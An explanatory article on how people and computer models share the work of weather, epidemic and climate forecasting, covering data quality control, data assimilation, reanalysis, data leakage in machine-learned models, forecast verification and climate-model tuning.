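# How people and models share the work of scientific forecasting

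## What a forecasting system is and where people work in it

A scientific forecast is a statement about a future state of the natural world, such as tomorrow's rainfall, the path of a hurricane or the number of influenza cases next month. It is based on observations of the present and a model of how the present turns into the future, usually a computer program. A forecasting system is the whole process that leads from the observations to the forecast an organisation publishes, including the models and the people who work with them. Weather services have run such systems with computer models since the 1950s and publish their procedures in some detail, so the steps are easiest to see in a weather forecast. An epidemic forecast follows much the same steps, but uses case reports instead of measurements from weather balloons.

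People do three kinds of work in a forecasting system. Data curation means selecting, checking, correcting and documenting the data that a model learns from or starts from. Tuning means setting a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that theory and observation do not fully determine, so that its output matches chosen observations. Interpretation means reading a model's output, deciding how far to trust it, and changing or explaining it for those who will use it. People also design models and write their code, mostly long before any particular forecast.

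### From observations to a starting state

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) is an intergovernmental body that runs one of the leading global models. *Monitoring the ECMWF forecast system* (Prates, 2021) lists the system's basic steps as observations, quality control, data assimilation (which produces the starting state), forecast, dissemination and evaluation. In a national weather service, dissemination also includes a forecaster's interpretation of the output and the decision to issue it.

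A forecast that starts from the state of the atmosphere at 12:00 UTC uses measurements from balloons, buoys, aircraft, satellites and ground stations. People site and inspect the instruments, and train the observers who still report by hand. In the United States, the National Weather Service's *Observational Quality Control* (2017) describes the checks that follow. Software inside the automated ground stations withholds suspect readings. Staff and other software check the data again within an hour or two, and a slower review follows.

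At the national modelling centre, automated programs weigh, correct and delete data, and staff can change or delete values or override the programs' decisions. A senior duty meteorologist makes the final decision on upper-air measurements, including those from satellites and aircraft. Sites that keep sending bad data can go on a reject list until somebody fixes the problem.

All of this is data curation, though few people now look at individual readings, because there are far too many. Software processes most of the data, and people manage its rules and exceptions. *Automatic checking of observations at ECMWF* (Dahoui, Bormann and Isaksen, 2014) describes an automatic system that ECMWF has used since 2008 to warn staff when the quality or availability of incoming data suddenly changes. A later addition searches the list of excluded stations for any whose data have improved enough to be reconsidered.

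The model needs a value at every point of its grid, and the observations cover only some of them. Data assimilation fills the gaps by combining the observations with a short forecast made from the previous starting state. The UK's national weather service, the Met Office (2025), does this every six hours for the globe and every hour for its UK model. ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026) gives the procedure for its own physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). The software first drops blacklisted observations, thins out dense ones and tests the rest against the short forecast. It then looks for the correction δx to the short forecast that makes the following quantity as small as possible (two further terms, for model error and for spurious fast waves, are left out here):

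J(δx) = ½ δxᵀB⁻¹δx + ½ (Hδx − d)ᵀR⁻¹(Hδx − d)

Here d is the gap between the observations and the short forecast, and H converts the model's variables into the quantities the instruments measure. B and R describe the likely size of the errors in the short forecast and the observations, respectively. The first term penalises distance from the short forecast, and the second penalises distance from the observations.

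For a single temperature at a single place, the correction to the short forecast equals d × B / (B + R). Suppose the short forecast gives 10°C with an error variance (B) of 1, and a thermometer reads 12°C with an error variance (R) of 3. The difference (d) is 2°C, so the correction is 2 × 1/4 = 0.5°C and the model starts from 10.5°C. If the two variances were swapped, it would start from 11.5°C.

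So the starting state depends on how much error the system assumes in each source. Software estimates part of this from the data, but people also adjust it, which is called tuning. In a recent version, ECMWF lowered the error it assumes at high altitude for certain satellite measurements, which record how navigation signals bend on their way through the atmosphere. Those measurements now have more influence on the starting state of the stratosphere. In the test against the short forecast, a correct reading of something very unusual can look like an instrument fault, which is a good reason to let a meteorologist overrule the software.

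### Two kinds of model, and why services run them many times

A physics-based model solves the equations of fluid motion for the atmosphere, step by step into the future. It uses simplified formulas for processes too small for its grid, such as the formation of individual clouds. These formulas contain many of the parameters that people tune.

A machine-learned weather model learns from decades of past weather instead of solving such equations. It is usually a neural network, a large set of numerical operations that a training program adjusts until the network can predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one. Training takes a lot of computing, but the finished model produces a global forecast in minutes.

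Current machine-learned systems largely take both their training data and their starting states from traditional models, according to *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting* (Dueben, Bauer and colleagues, 2026). The training data are mostly reanalyses, which are gridded reconstructions of past weather that combine old observations with a physical model. This dependence may weaken. Google's WeatherNext 3 takes in live satellite and other observations directly, according to the Met Office's *Exploring future forecasting* (November 2026). The Met Office is testing that model in experimental settings and keeps physics-based models as the foundation of its forecasts.

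ECMWF runs both a physics-based system and a machine-learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), in daily service. Its May 2026 upgrade of the physics-based system changed the starting states for forecasts, and the existing AIFS did worse when it began from them. To fix this, Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, had five months of trial data from the new system. When they used only the new data for a final round of training, the model either overfitted (learned the quirks of those few months) or failed to pick up the change. Mixing the new data with older data worked better.

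The retrained model smoothed the weather less than its predecessor and scored slightly worse on standard error measures. The reduced smoothing hurt its score because a sharp storm in slightly the wrong place counts as an error twice, once where the storm was and once where the forecast put it. Chantry and colleagues judged the sharper forecasts more useful and released them. They also accepted some larger losses, with errors in Arctic surface temperature up to 30% worse when scored against ECMWF's own analysis. They could not decide from error measures alone, because the decision was partly about which errors matter.

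The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in the starting state can grow into very different outcomes, as Justin Shenolikar and two colleagues explained in the science magazine Eos in October 2025. This affects both kinds of model, so forecasting services run an ensemble of many forecasts with slightly different starting points or model settings. If 10 of 50 runs bring heavy rain to a city, the raw probability is 20%. Forecasters have grounds for confidence when the runs stay close together, but a single prediction would mislead if the runs scatter.

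The raw probabilities need checking too, since an event forecast at 20% should happen about one time in five. Stuart, Hartfield and colleagues (2022), in *The Evolving Role of Humans in Weather Prediction and Communication*, point out that most ensembles are not this reliable until somebody calibrates them. Large ensembles now take much less computing because of machine learning. Google DeepMind's model can generate 1,000 scenarios for each cyclone, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

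### From raw output to an issued forecast

A model's raw output contains recurring errors. The model may forecast temperatures that are too low in one valley, or spread rain over a whole grid square when it falls on only one corner. Statistical correction uses relationships between past forecasts and outcomes to remove such errors.

People tune the model, and they also have to tune the software that corrects its output when the model changes. ECMWF recalibrates the decision trees behind ecPoint, a method for correcting output such as rainfall, with each new version of its physics-based system (ECMWF, 2026). The May 2026 version changed how the model represents convection, the rising of warm, moist air that produces showers, and rain that forms over the sea now travels further inland in the model. The old decision trees would have kept correcting for errors that the new version no longer makes.

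A forecaster then interprets the output by comparing it with the latest observations and with models from other centres. The Met Office's *What do meteorologists do?* gives the example of a morning with more cloud than the model predicted. The extra cloud keeps the day cooler, so the night starts from a lower temperature and may turn foggy. If it does, the sun's energy the next day goes into clearing the fog instead of warming the air, which can affect whether showers form. A forecaster who notices the extra cloud early can adjust the forecast for all of these effects.

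Stuart and colleagues report that forecasters in the United States choose a model or a blend of models to fill a digital map, then edit the values on it. An edit made before the forecast goes out is called an override. The fog example shows how an override could help, but we can only tell how often overrides help by scoring the forecasts.

Deadlines limit what a forecaster can use. The US National Hurricane Center releases each forecast three hours after its nominal starting time, so the 12:00 forecast goes out at 15:00, but the main US global model does not finish its own 12:00 run until about 16:00. Software therefore takes the model's 06:00 run, smooths it and shifts it so that the storm sits where observers found it at 12:00 (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026, *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*). Forecasters use this adjusted run alongside statistical models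 and consensus aids, which average several models. Dan Brown, who heads operations at the center, told the news agency AFP that individual models can "wildly flip" from one cycle to the next. The center's specialists decide which models best capture a given storm and how to blend them, and the center issues the result as its own forecast.

The forecaster's job has changed a great deal in seventy years. The University of Utah's *The Role of the Weather Forecaster* describes how, before computer models, forecasters relied on observations, experience and pattern recognition, and projected current movements forward in a straight line. The Irish Times' *The defeat of meteorology as an art form* describes them using pencil and rubber to sketch fronts from an earlier chart, then refining the sketch against temperature and humidity. Data assimilation now automates a very similar process. The first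 operational computer model arrived in about 1955. By the 1970s statistical corrections were competing with forecasters, who could still improve on the coarse models by adding local detail. Today forecasters mostly select, edit and supervise, and watch for automated steps that go wrong. Stuart and colleagues expect that as models become more accurate, forecasters will edit only for high-impact weather.

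### Scoring the forecast

Verification, the scoring of forecasts against what happened, needs people as well as software. A program can measure the distance between a storm's predicted position and its real one, but somebody has to establish the real one. After each hurricane season, the National Hurricane Center scores its forecasts against a "best track", its own reconstruction of each storm from all the available data. Analysts deliberately smooth out short wobbles, so the best track may lie 5 to 10 miles from where the eye was at a given hour.

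An error in miles does not show whether a forecast was good, because some storms are easier to predict than others. Skill allows for this by comparing the forecast with a simple baseline:

skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

If the baseline error is 200 nautical miles and the forecast error is 60, skill is 100 × (200 − 60) / 200, or 70%. For an easier storm, with a baseline error of 100, the same forecast error gives a skill of 40%. A forecast worse than the baseline has negative skill.

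The center's baseline for storm tracks is CLIPER5, a statistical model that uses a storm's current motion and the past behaviour of storms but no information about the current atmosphere. Critics have argued that it measures forecast difficulty poorly and that a consensus of models would be a fairer baseline for judging forecasters. In response, Cangialosi and colleagues cite an unpublished study by the center covering 1990 to 2009, in which CLIPER5's errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variance in official track errors at 24 hours but only 23% at 120 hours. They conclude that the baseline suits whole seasons but is less useful for a single storm.

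The critics have the better case on the narrower question of what people contribute, because skill measured against CLIPER5 includes everything the models achieved. Suppose a consensus aid in the example above had an error of 62 miles. The issued forecast would still score 70% against the simple baseline but only about 3% against the consensus aid, and only the second figure measures what the forecaster added. Judging a forecasting system therefore requires knowing which baseline a skill score uses.

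### Forecast range and the speed of learning

Forecast error grows with range. In the Atlantic in 2025, the center's average track error rose from 20 nautical miles at 12 hours to 162 at five days. The sources of error also change. Over a few days, much depends on the starting state of the atmosphere. Over a season, the effect of that starting state has mostly faded, and the remaining predictability comes from slower influences such as ocean temperature. Over decades, the outcome also depends on what people do, so climate scientists issue projections, which are forecasts conditional on stated assumptions such as a given path of emissions.

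Range also determines how soon people discover a mistake. A five-day forecast can have a first score within a week, even if the official one waits for the best track. A service that issues one every day collects about 3,650 scored forecasts in ten years. A seasonal forecast issued monthly yields 120 in that time, many of them covering overlapping periods, and each takes months to score. A projection for 2060 yields none, and even in 2060 the test will be clean only if emissions have followed the assumed path.

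Fast feedback lets an organisation practise forecasting before it publishes. The National Hurricane Center began making four- and five-day forecasts in 2001 but waited until 2003 to publish them, after two seasons of results. For related reasons, some models improve faster than others. Dueben and colleagues estimate that moving from research to daily use usually takes about a year for weather models and much longer for climate models. A weather forecaster who wrongly overrides a model on Monday can find out by Saturday. Climate modellers have to rely largely on hindcasts, which are forecasts of past periods whose outcome is already known, and they may have used some of the same observations to tune the model.

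## Choosing and cleaning the data

People decide what goes into the historical record that a hindcast depends on. They also decide which observations a new forecast starts from and which years of weather a machine-learned model trains on.

### Which sources to admit

The Global Historical Climatology Network is a collection of temperature and rainfall records from weather stations around the world. Peterson, Vose and colleagues assembled its second version from more than 30 existing datasets, as they describe in *Global Historical Climatology Network (GHCN) Quality Control of Monthly Temperature Data* (1998). They left out records that other researchers had already adjusted, because these would not match unadjusted records from nearby stations. They also left out monthly averages calculated from the reports that stations transmit for daily forecasting, which could differ by as much as 0.5°C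 from the stations' own monthly summaries. This reduced recent coverage, since about 8,000 stations sent the daily reports and only about 1,650 sent the summaries. Someone monitoring the current month might reasonably have used the daily reports instead.

Some bad data sources are discovered only when a person goes to look. Peterson and colleagues describe a meteorologist who noticed that temperatures at one tropical station varied oddly little. When the meteorologist visited, the observer showed off the station's instrument shelter. Nobody had ever sent him any instruments, so each day he walked to the shelter, guessed the temperature and wrote it down.

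The people who run a live forecasting system keep changing which data sources inform the model's starting state. In January 2026 ECMWF stopped using one channel of a satellite temperature sounder because its noise was increasing. In March it left out another instrument for eight days while staff dealt with a new file format. It began using a new instrument on the Metop-D satellite after successful tests, then excluded some of that instrument's data in April while the satellite drifted to a different orbit.

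### Automatic checks and their thresholds

Quality control has to catch a temperature of 24°C mistyped as 42°C without discarding a real heatwave. *Comprehensive Automated Quality Assurance of Daily Surface Observations* (Durre, Menne and colleagues, 2010) describes 19 automatic tests for the network's daily data, which then held more than 1.5 billion values. The first tests look for obvious faults, such as two years with identical readings. Later ones compare each value with the station's own history, the days on either side and the neighbouring stations. The order matters because each test ignores values that earlier tests have flagged, so a wildly wrong reading cannot distort the comparison with neighbours.

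People set the thresholds by inspecting samples. For each range of possible thresholds, Durre and colleagues drew about ten flagged values at random and judged whether each was wrong, checking the observer's paper form where they had a scan. They counted a plausible value as a false positive and a doubtful one as half a false positive. They chose the threshold that caught the most errors while keeping false positives to at most one in five flagged values.

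With a sample of only ten, a test whose flags were wrong 30% of the time would still show two or fewer false positives about 38% of the time. Durre and colleagues acknowledge this sampling error and the subjectivity of the judgments. The finished system did much better than the limit for a single test. It flagged 3.6 million values, or 0.24% of the total, and they estimate that 1–2% of those flags were mistaken. That is still 36,000 to 72,000 good readings marked as errors, and some are probably real extremes, which matter most to anyone studying heatwaves or floods. An older practice was to set a threshold so that it flagged a chosen share of the data. Durre, Menne and Vose (2008) point out in *Strategies for Evaluating Quality Assurance Procedures* that this does not necessarily show how well a test detects true errors.

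Peterson and colleagues looked for a natural threshold in their monthly data. They counted an unusually warm month as bad if the five nearest stations were all colder than normal, and an unusually cold month as bad if all five were warmer than normal. The share of bad values stayed near 0.5% up to 2.5 standard deviations from the station's average, then rose to 1.83% between 3 and 4. They therefore marked anything beyond 2.5 as suspect but kept it if data from neighbouring stations supported it. They rejected any value beyond 5 regardless of the neighbouring data, because a whole country sometimes transmits its data with the decimal point in the wrong place, which gives neighbouring stations the same error. Comparisons between neighbouring stations can also mislead in mountains, where cold air collects in the valleys at night. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the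 parent agency of the US weather service, therefore allows for differences in elevation when it compares stations.

People still check data by hand where readings are few and valuable. The instruments on a weather balloon measure the atmosphere from the ground upwards, and the National Weather Service's *Why must radiosonde data be checked for accuracy?* tells observers to check each ascent before they send the data. They must delete an entire bad layer, because it is very hard to tell which points within it are good. Duty meteorologists then check the data again. The National Weather Service's *Monthly Raob Data Manual Quality Control Report* (2026) says that in March 2026 they deleted suspiciously light winds from a balloon over Riverton, Wyoming. They also deleted temperatures and humidities from one over Del Rio, Texas, where evaporation from a wet sensor had apparently distorted the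 readings.

People can also confirm or correct data that software would only flag. The Illinois State Water Survey (2011) typed in American weather records from before 1893 and had staff compare flagged values with the original forms. Across 40 stations, 31% of the flagged values matched the form and staff could correct another 52%, but checking by hand is not feasible for 1.5 billion values.

### The Antarctic ozone readings

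The best-known story about quality control is about the ozone hole. In the popular version, NASA's software threw away the satellite's low ozone readings over Antarctica as errors, so NASA missed the hole until British scientists found it from the ground. Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey did publish first, in *Nature* in May 1985. Their instrument at Halley Bay had recorded a fall in October ozone from about 300 Dobson units, the standard measure of the ozone overhead, to about 200.

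Richard McPeters, who worked on the satellite data at NASA, later gave a different account. The software flagged readings below 180 units, lower than anyone had reliably reported before 1983, but did not delete them. In 1984, before Farman's paper came out, the team noticed a sudden increase in flagged values for October 1983. They compared these values with data from the ground station at the South Pole, which had reported about 300 units. The ground reading later proved to be wrong. The team decided that the satellite data were correct and submitted the result to a conference for the summer of 1985, but Farman's paper had appeared by then.

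The popular account is right that the checks delayed the discovery of the ozone hole, but wrong that they deleted the data. The threshold came from past experience, and ozone had moved outside it. The software flagged the suspect values, and people eventually asked why there were so many. Flags are therefore useful only if someone is responsible for reviewing them, especially when they cluster in one place or season.

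### Repairing breaks in station records

A reading can be perfectly accurate and still mislead if the station has moved. Suppose a station with a 40-year record moves to a cooler site halfway through, and the move lowers its readings by 0.6°C. A straight line fitted to the record then contains a false trend:

false trend = −1.5 × step / length = −1.5 × 0.6 / 40 = −0.0225°C per year

That is about −0.23°C per decade. The slope of a fitted line is the covariance of temperature and time divided by the variance of time. For a drop of size s in the middle of a record of length L, the covariance is −sL/8 and the variance is L²/12, so the slope is −1.5s/L. If a fraction p of the record comes before the move, the factor of 1.5 becomes 6p(1 − p), which is largest when the move is at the midpoint.

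If the region is warming by 0.2°C per decade, the station's record will still show a slight cooling. Comparing it with neighbouring stations reveals the error, because they share the region's climate but did not move. The table gives average temperatures in °C, relative to each row's average for the first 20 years.

| | Years 1–20 | Years 21–40 |
|---|---|---|
| Station as recorded | 0.0 | −0.2 |
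| Average of neighbours | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| Station minus neighbours | 0.0 | −0.6 |

A drop of 0.6°C is easy to miss in the station's own record. If its yearly averages scatter by 0.7°C, the difference between two 20-year averages has a standard error of 0.7 × √(2/20), or 0.22°C, which is more than a third of the drop. Good neighbours have mostly the same warm and cold years, so the difference between station and neighbours might scatter by only 0.2°C. The standard error then falls to 0.06°C, and the drop stands out clearly.

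An analyst can date the move by adding up each year's departure from the average of the difference series. That average is −0.3°C, so the running total rises by 0.3 a year to a peak of 6.0 in year 20, then falls back to zero. Peterson and colleagues used a version of this test on individual station records. They tested ten years at a time because a real long-term trend also produces a high score. They then graphed the worst cases and made what they call a subjective decision about each.

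Once analysts have found a break, they usually shift the earlier part of the record to match the present site. They have to decide which neighbouring stations to trust and how large a break must be before they correct it. The method fails if all the stations get new thermometers in the same year, because the differences between them stay flat and the false trend stays in the record. Peterson and colleagues also kept the original readings because someone might later invent a better correction.

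Corrections to data can introduce new errors. For some years stations in French West Africa reported temperatures in kelvin, and someone later mistook values near 300 for Celsius readings with a misplaced decimal point and divided them by ten. At Bilma, in Niger, this made January readings 11°C too warm but May readings only 2°C too warm, so a check on single values would have passed most of the May readings. A test for changes in the variability of the whole record found the problem.

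### Building a reanalysis

Weather stations don't cover most of the globe. Reanalyses fill the gaps, which makes them critical for training machine-learned models (Zheng, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2025, *Machine Learning Workflows in Climate Modeling*). The most often used reanalysis is ECMWF's ERA5.

To build a reanalysis, scientists first choose a version of the model and keep it fixed for the whole period. Otherwise every upgrade would leave a jump in the record that looked like a change in the climate. They gather the old observations, decide which to exclude or correct, and specify how much error to assume in the observations and in the model's short forecasts. Software then runs data assimilation through the decades, a few hours at a time.

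A poor choice at any of these steps affects everyone who uses the result. In ERA5, the errors assumed for 2000 to 2006 made the lower stratosphere too cold, so ECMWF reran those years and released them as ERA5.1. Keeping the model fixed also does not correct for changes in the observations, which became far more plentiful once satellites arrived. Where there are few observations, a reanalysis is mostly the model's own forecast. This is why ERA5 has known biases in African rainfall, according to *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (Nath, Sow and colleagues, 2026). A model trained on ERA5 can learn those biases.

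### Training years and test years

The next decision is which years to use for training and which to keep for testing. A longer training period contains more storms, but its early decades come from a cooler climate. An April 2026 study in *Science Advances* found that machine-learned models still underperform on record-breaking weather and tend to predict conditions closer to past events, Mother Jones reported. Sebastian Engelke, who co-wrote the study, said that physics-based models do not have this problem because they work from rules about how conditions develop.

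The test years should contain nothing the model has already learned from. Otherwise the scores come out too good, a fault called data leakage. This can easily happen with weather data if a researcher assigns days to training and testing at random, because the model may train on Monday and Wednesday of a storm and then be tested on Tuesday. Testing on whole years that come after the training period avoids this. A subtler leak comes from the starting states. ERA5's state for 12:00 UTC also uses observations made as late as 21:00, so a model tested from it has information that no forecaster would have had at noon.

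In 2023 the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found reports of leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. They proposed that researchers fill in a standard information sheet to help detect it. Leakage still occurs, sometimes with the researchers' knowledge. Nath and colleagues compared how well three of Google's machine-learned models and ECMWF's physics-based system forecast African rainfall between 2020 and 2025. Developers had trained one of the models, GraphCast, on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017, but the versions tested had a final round of training on operational data from 2016 to 2022. Nath and colleagues accepted "some data leakage" to get more test years.

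They disclosed the leakage, and rainfall varies so much from year to year that a short test has its own problems. But the leakage can only make the machine-learned models look better, and their median advantage was only about 5%. A separate score for the years after 2022 would show how much of that advantage remains without the leakage.

### When the data change afterwards

Epidemic forecasters also have to work with incomplete counts of recent cases, because laboratories and hospitals report late and health agencies revise their figures for weeks. Suppose there were 900 cases last week and 1,000 this week, but only 800 of this week's have been reported when the forecaster checks. The epidemic is growing but appears to be shrinking. If 80% of cases are usually reported by this point, the forecaster can divide 800 by 0.8 to get 1,000, but this estimate will be too low if a holiday has delayed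 the reports.

The same revisions can make a hindcast look better than it should. A researcher who downloads the data a year later gets the final figure of 1,000, which nobody had at the time. A fair test has to use the numbers as they stood on the day of each forecast, so somebody must save every version. The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University saves these versions for many American health statistics.

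Weather data change when a weather service upgrades its physics-based model. ECMWF's upgrade on 12 May 2026 affected many types of data at once, and ECMWF had to retrain its machine-learned model. Upgrades also complicate comparisons, because a test period can span several versions of the physics-based model. Nath and colleagues note that the grid spacing of ECMWF's ensemble shrank from about 18 km to 9 km in June 2023, in the middle of their test period, and that later changes affected its rainfall forecasts.

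Faults in a published dataset can look like real events. *HealDA* (2026), which describes a machine-learned system that produces starting states from observations, reports month-long gaps in the satellite data used for testing. The paper suggests that the satellites were working throughout and that an error in preparing the dataset caused the gaps.

### The dispute over American weather balloons

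In the United States, the argument in 2025 and 2026 was about weather observations that were not being made. By March 2025 the National Weather Service had announced that it was reducing or ending balloon launches at 11 sites, about one in nine, according to ABC News' *Experts say US weather forecasts will worsen as DOGE cuts balloon launches*. CBS News' *National Weather Service faces hurricane season with less experienced staff, missing data* (2026) reported that the service lost about 15% of its staff to federal cuts in 2025. The gaps had grown by March 2026, when at least ten stations had no reports for the 12:00 UTC model run all month, according to the service's quality-control log. Broken ground equipment caused some of the other gaps in the log.

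On 13 April 2026 tornadoes struck eastern Kansas after a morning forecast that gave them almost no chance. Crews had launched no weather balloons that morning across an area about 1,000 miles wide, centred on the Southwest, according to HPPR's *Kansas and Missouri are surprised by tornadoes after weather service cuts* (2026). They launched balloons in the early afternoon, when storms were already forming. Representative Amo (2026) and other members of Congress complained that the tornado watch had come only 30 minutes before the first touchdown, and asked whether the weather service had assessed the risk of launching fewer balloons.

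The weather service replied that almost all its launch sites were working normally and that its models showed "no evidence of degradation". NOAA denied that the launch schedule had caused it to miss any tornadoes, and as of July nobody had measured a decline in forecast quality, according to The Korea Times' *Your weather app could soon develop blind spots* (2026). The meteorologist Cliff Mass (2025) had similarly argued that balloons now supply a very small share of the data, so losing a few probably has very little effect, though he wanted the network restored and then tested properly.

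Recent experiments partly support the sceptics. In *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026), researchers withheld a random 30% of ground stations from a machine-learned model, and its errors barely changed. Withholding 50% raised them only modestly. In the *HealDA* tests, long gaps in satellite data raised most errors by 5–10%. But withholding half the ground stations at random still leaves some in every region, whereas the missing balloons left one large gap in the upper-air data, upwind of the storms.

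The service replied that its models improve every year because of better computers and methods, but they could improve and still be worse than they would have been with all the balloons. A fairer test would run the same model twice over a period with complete data, once with all the balloons and once without the ones in question. Even then, an average over many days could hide a large effect on one tornado outbreak. Losing the balloons probably reduced average accuracy only slightly, but nobody has shown whether they would have changed the Kansas forecast.

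The service has since told its offices to return to the old schedule, according to CBS News' *National Weather Service ordered to resume twice-daily weather balloon launches*. Normal morning launches resumed on 1 November, according to Gerard (2026), a retired weather service meteorologist, in *NWS resumes normal morning balloon releases at CONUS upper air sites*. In the lower 48 states, 43 stations were available to the 12:00 run on 10 March (National Weather Service, *Senior Duty Meteorologist NWS Administrative Message*, 2026) and 64 on 15 November (National Weather Service message for that day). Gerard considers the evidence about the models mixed. He is more certain that the gaps made forecasters less confident in their analyses and in the model output, and he notes that Alaska's gaps appear to continue.

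### The record used for scoring

People also curate the data they score forecasts against. Analysts smooth the National Hurricane Center's best track subjectively, as Cangialosi and colleagues acknowledge, and they can tell which wobbles were unrepresentative much more easily after the storm than during it. A forecaster who correctly reports where the eye is at noon can therefore be scored as wrong about the storm's current position. This error matters more for a 12-hour forecast than for a five-day one, because the average 12-hour error is much smaller.

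The analysts' judgment also determines which forecasts the center scores. It scores a forecast only if the final best track classifies the system as a tropical or subtropical cyclone both when the forecast began and at the time being predicted. If analysts decide after the season that a storm had lost its tropical character by a certain time, the center excludes forecasts of its later positions from the statistics.

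African rainfall has no single agreed record. Rain gauges are sparse and declining in number, so Nath and colleagues scored every model separately against three datasets that blend satellite and gauge data in different ways. If they had pooled the datasets, a model that shared one dataset's errors could have scored better without anyone noticing.

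## Tuning the model

Good data still leave a physics-based model unfinished, because its developers have to choose values for its parameters. Many of these concern clouds.

### Clouds smaller than a grid cell

A global climate model divides the atmosphere into cells, often about 100 km wide, and calculates a single temperature and humidity for each one. Most clouds are much smaller than a cell. *Process-based climate model development harnessing machine learning* (Hourdin, Williamson and colleagues, 2020) states that a model needs a grid of about 2 km or finer to simulate the air motions in deep storm clouds directly, and about 300 m or finer for shallow convection near the ground. With coarser grids, modellers use a parameterisation, a simplified formula that estimates the combined effect of small-scale processes from the cell's averages.

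Cloud cover shows why such a formula has free parameters. Moisture varies within a cell, so some of the air can be saturated and cloudy while the average relative humidity is still below 100%. In one common parameterisation, cloud starts to form when the average humidity, h, passes a critical value, c:

cloudy fraction = 1 − √((1 − h) / (1 − c))

At an average humidity of 90%, a critical value of 80% gives a cloudy fraction of 29%, and a critical value of 70% gives 42%. Theory does not fix the critical value, because it represents how much the humidity varies inside a cell, which differs between a calm ocean and a mountain range. This variation also depends on the size of the cell, which is one reason modellers have to retune after changing the grid.

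Some parameters correspond to a measurable quantity, such as how fast ice crystals fall, but the model may use one number for crystals of many shapes and sizes. Others exist only because of a simplification. The French atmospheric model LMDZ represents all the plumes of warm air rising through a cell as one average plume, so nobody can measure how fast that plume mixes with its surroundings. Errors also spread, because the cloud formula uses the results of the convection formula, and the radiation calculation uses the results of the cloud formula.

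### Tuning by hand

Modellers have traditionally tuned by trial and error. In 2012 Thorsten Mauritsen and colleagues described in detail how they tuned the climate model of the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg, and in 2017 Frédéric Hourdin and other modellers published a survey of practice across the field. Modellers usually prioritise the energy balance at the top of the atmosphere, which they adjust mainly through cloud parameters because clouds both reflect sunlight and trap heat.

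The Earth absorbs about 240 watts per square metre (W/m²) of sunlight and emits nearly as much heat to space. If a model gets the difference wrong, its oceans can steadily warm or cool during a long simulation. In *Tuning the ICON-A 2.6.4 climate model*, Bonnet, Pastori and colleagues (2025) aimed for a surplus of 0 to 1 W/m² in ICON-A, the atmospheric part of a German climate model. An error of half a per cent in the absorbed sunlight is 1.2 W/m², more than the whole target range.

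Hourdin and colleagues tuned the French IPSL climate model, which uses LMDZ, for the sixth round of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP6), the main international comparison of climate models. This took more than two years and 15 versions. For each version, they ran the atmosphere alone for a couple of simulated years with prescribed sea surface temperatures, changing 3 to 10 parameters one at a time. Then they tested a new combination of values. Each version took one to five rounds of this.

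Changing one parameter at a time can miss combinations, since two changes that each make the model worse may improve it together. Hand tuning is also hard for others to reproduce because it depends so much on the modeller's experience. But that experience is useful. The IPSL team kept comparing the model's clouds with detailed simulations of real cloud types to check that they had not improved the global averages by making the clouds less realistic.

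### Turning the choice into a score

Modellers can make their priorities explicit with a misfit score. For each target they take the gap between model and observation, divide it by a standard error, square it, multiply it by a weight and add up the results:

misfit = Σ wᵢ × ((modelᵢ − observedᵢ) / σᵢ)²

Here σᵢ is the standard error for target i and wᵢ is its weight. The table compares two settings of a model with two targets. The misses are in standard errors, and a lower misfit is better.

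| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation miss | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Rainfall miss | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Misfit with equal weights | 0.25 + 4 = 4.25 | 2.25 + 1 = 3.25 |
| Misfit with radiation weighted four to one | 1 + 4 = 5 | 9 + 1 = 10 |

B is the better choice if radiation and rainfall count equally, and A is better if radiation counts four times as much. The choice changes when radiation counts 1.5 times as much as rainfall. Observations cannot settle which weight is right, because that depends on what the model is for. Someone projecting global temperature may care most about radiation, while someone planning reservoirs may care more about rain.

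The standard errors also act as weights, because halving one has the same effect as multiplying that target's weight by four. In *Calibrating the GAMIL3-1° climate model using a derivative-free optimization method*, Liang, Tett and colleagues (2025) used a score of this kind to tune a Chinese atmospheric model. For most variables, they estimated the observational error from the difference between two datasets. To this they added twice the model's own random variation, measured with 20 runs from almost identical starting states, because the real atmosphere varies randomly too. They gave the global energy balance a deliberately small uncertainty of 0.15 W/m², which forced the search to keep the balance close to its target.

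The difference between two datasets is only a rough guide to their error. If both share a fault, they will agree closely, and the score will heavily penalise a model for not matching their incorrect values.

### How automatic tuning works

A computer can search for good settings, but every trial requires a run of the climate model. According to *Calibration and Uncertainty Quantification of Convective Parameters in an Idealized GCM* (Dunbar, Garbuno-Inigo and colleagues, 2021), standard statistical methods that also estimate the uncertainty need about 100,000 runs, more than any climate centre can carry out. The paper's method needs about 100.

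Many groups save runs by using an emulator, a fast statistical stand-in for the model. One widely used method, history matching, works like this:

1. People choose the parameters, a plausible range for each and the observations to match.
2. They run the full model with a few dozen combinations of values, spread across those ranges.
3. A program fits the emulator to the results. For any new combination, the emulator gives a predicted output and a margin of error, which grows with distance from the combinations already run.
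4. The program uses the emulator to predict the output of hundreds of thousands of combinations and calculates an "implausibility" score for each.
5. It discards the combinations that score above a cutoff, usually 3. The full model then runs a sample of those that remain, and the cycle repeats with a better emulator and a smaller range of possibilities.

The score divides the gap between observation and prediction by the error we would expect:

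implausibility = |observed − predicted| / √(V₁ + V₂ + V₃)

V₁, V₂ and V₃ are the variances of the emulator's error, the observation's error and the model's own error. V₃ is included because even the best setting will not match reality exactly. The cutoff is 3 because, for any continuous distribution with a single peak, at most about 5% of values lie more than three standard deviations from the mean.

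Suppose satellites measure 240 W/m² of absorbed sunlight and the emulator predicts 243.5 for one combination of parameter values. With variances of 1, 0.25 and 1, the implausibility is 3.5/√2.25, or 2.3, so the combination is kept. More model runs nearby then reduce the emulator's variance from 1 to 0.09 without changing its prediction. The implausibility rises to 3.5/√1.34, or 3.02, just enough to exclude the combination.

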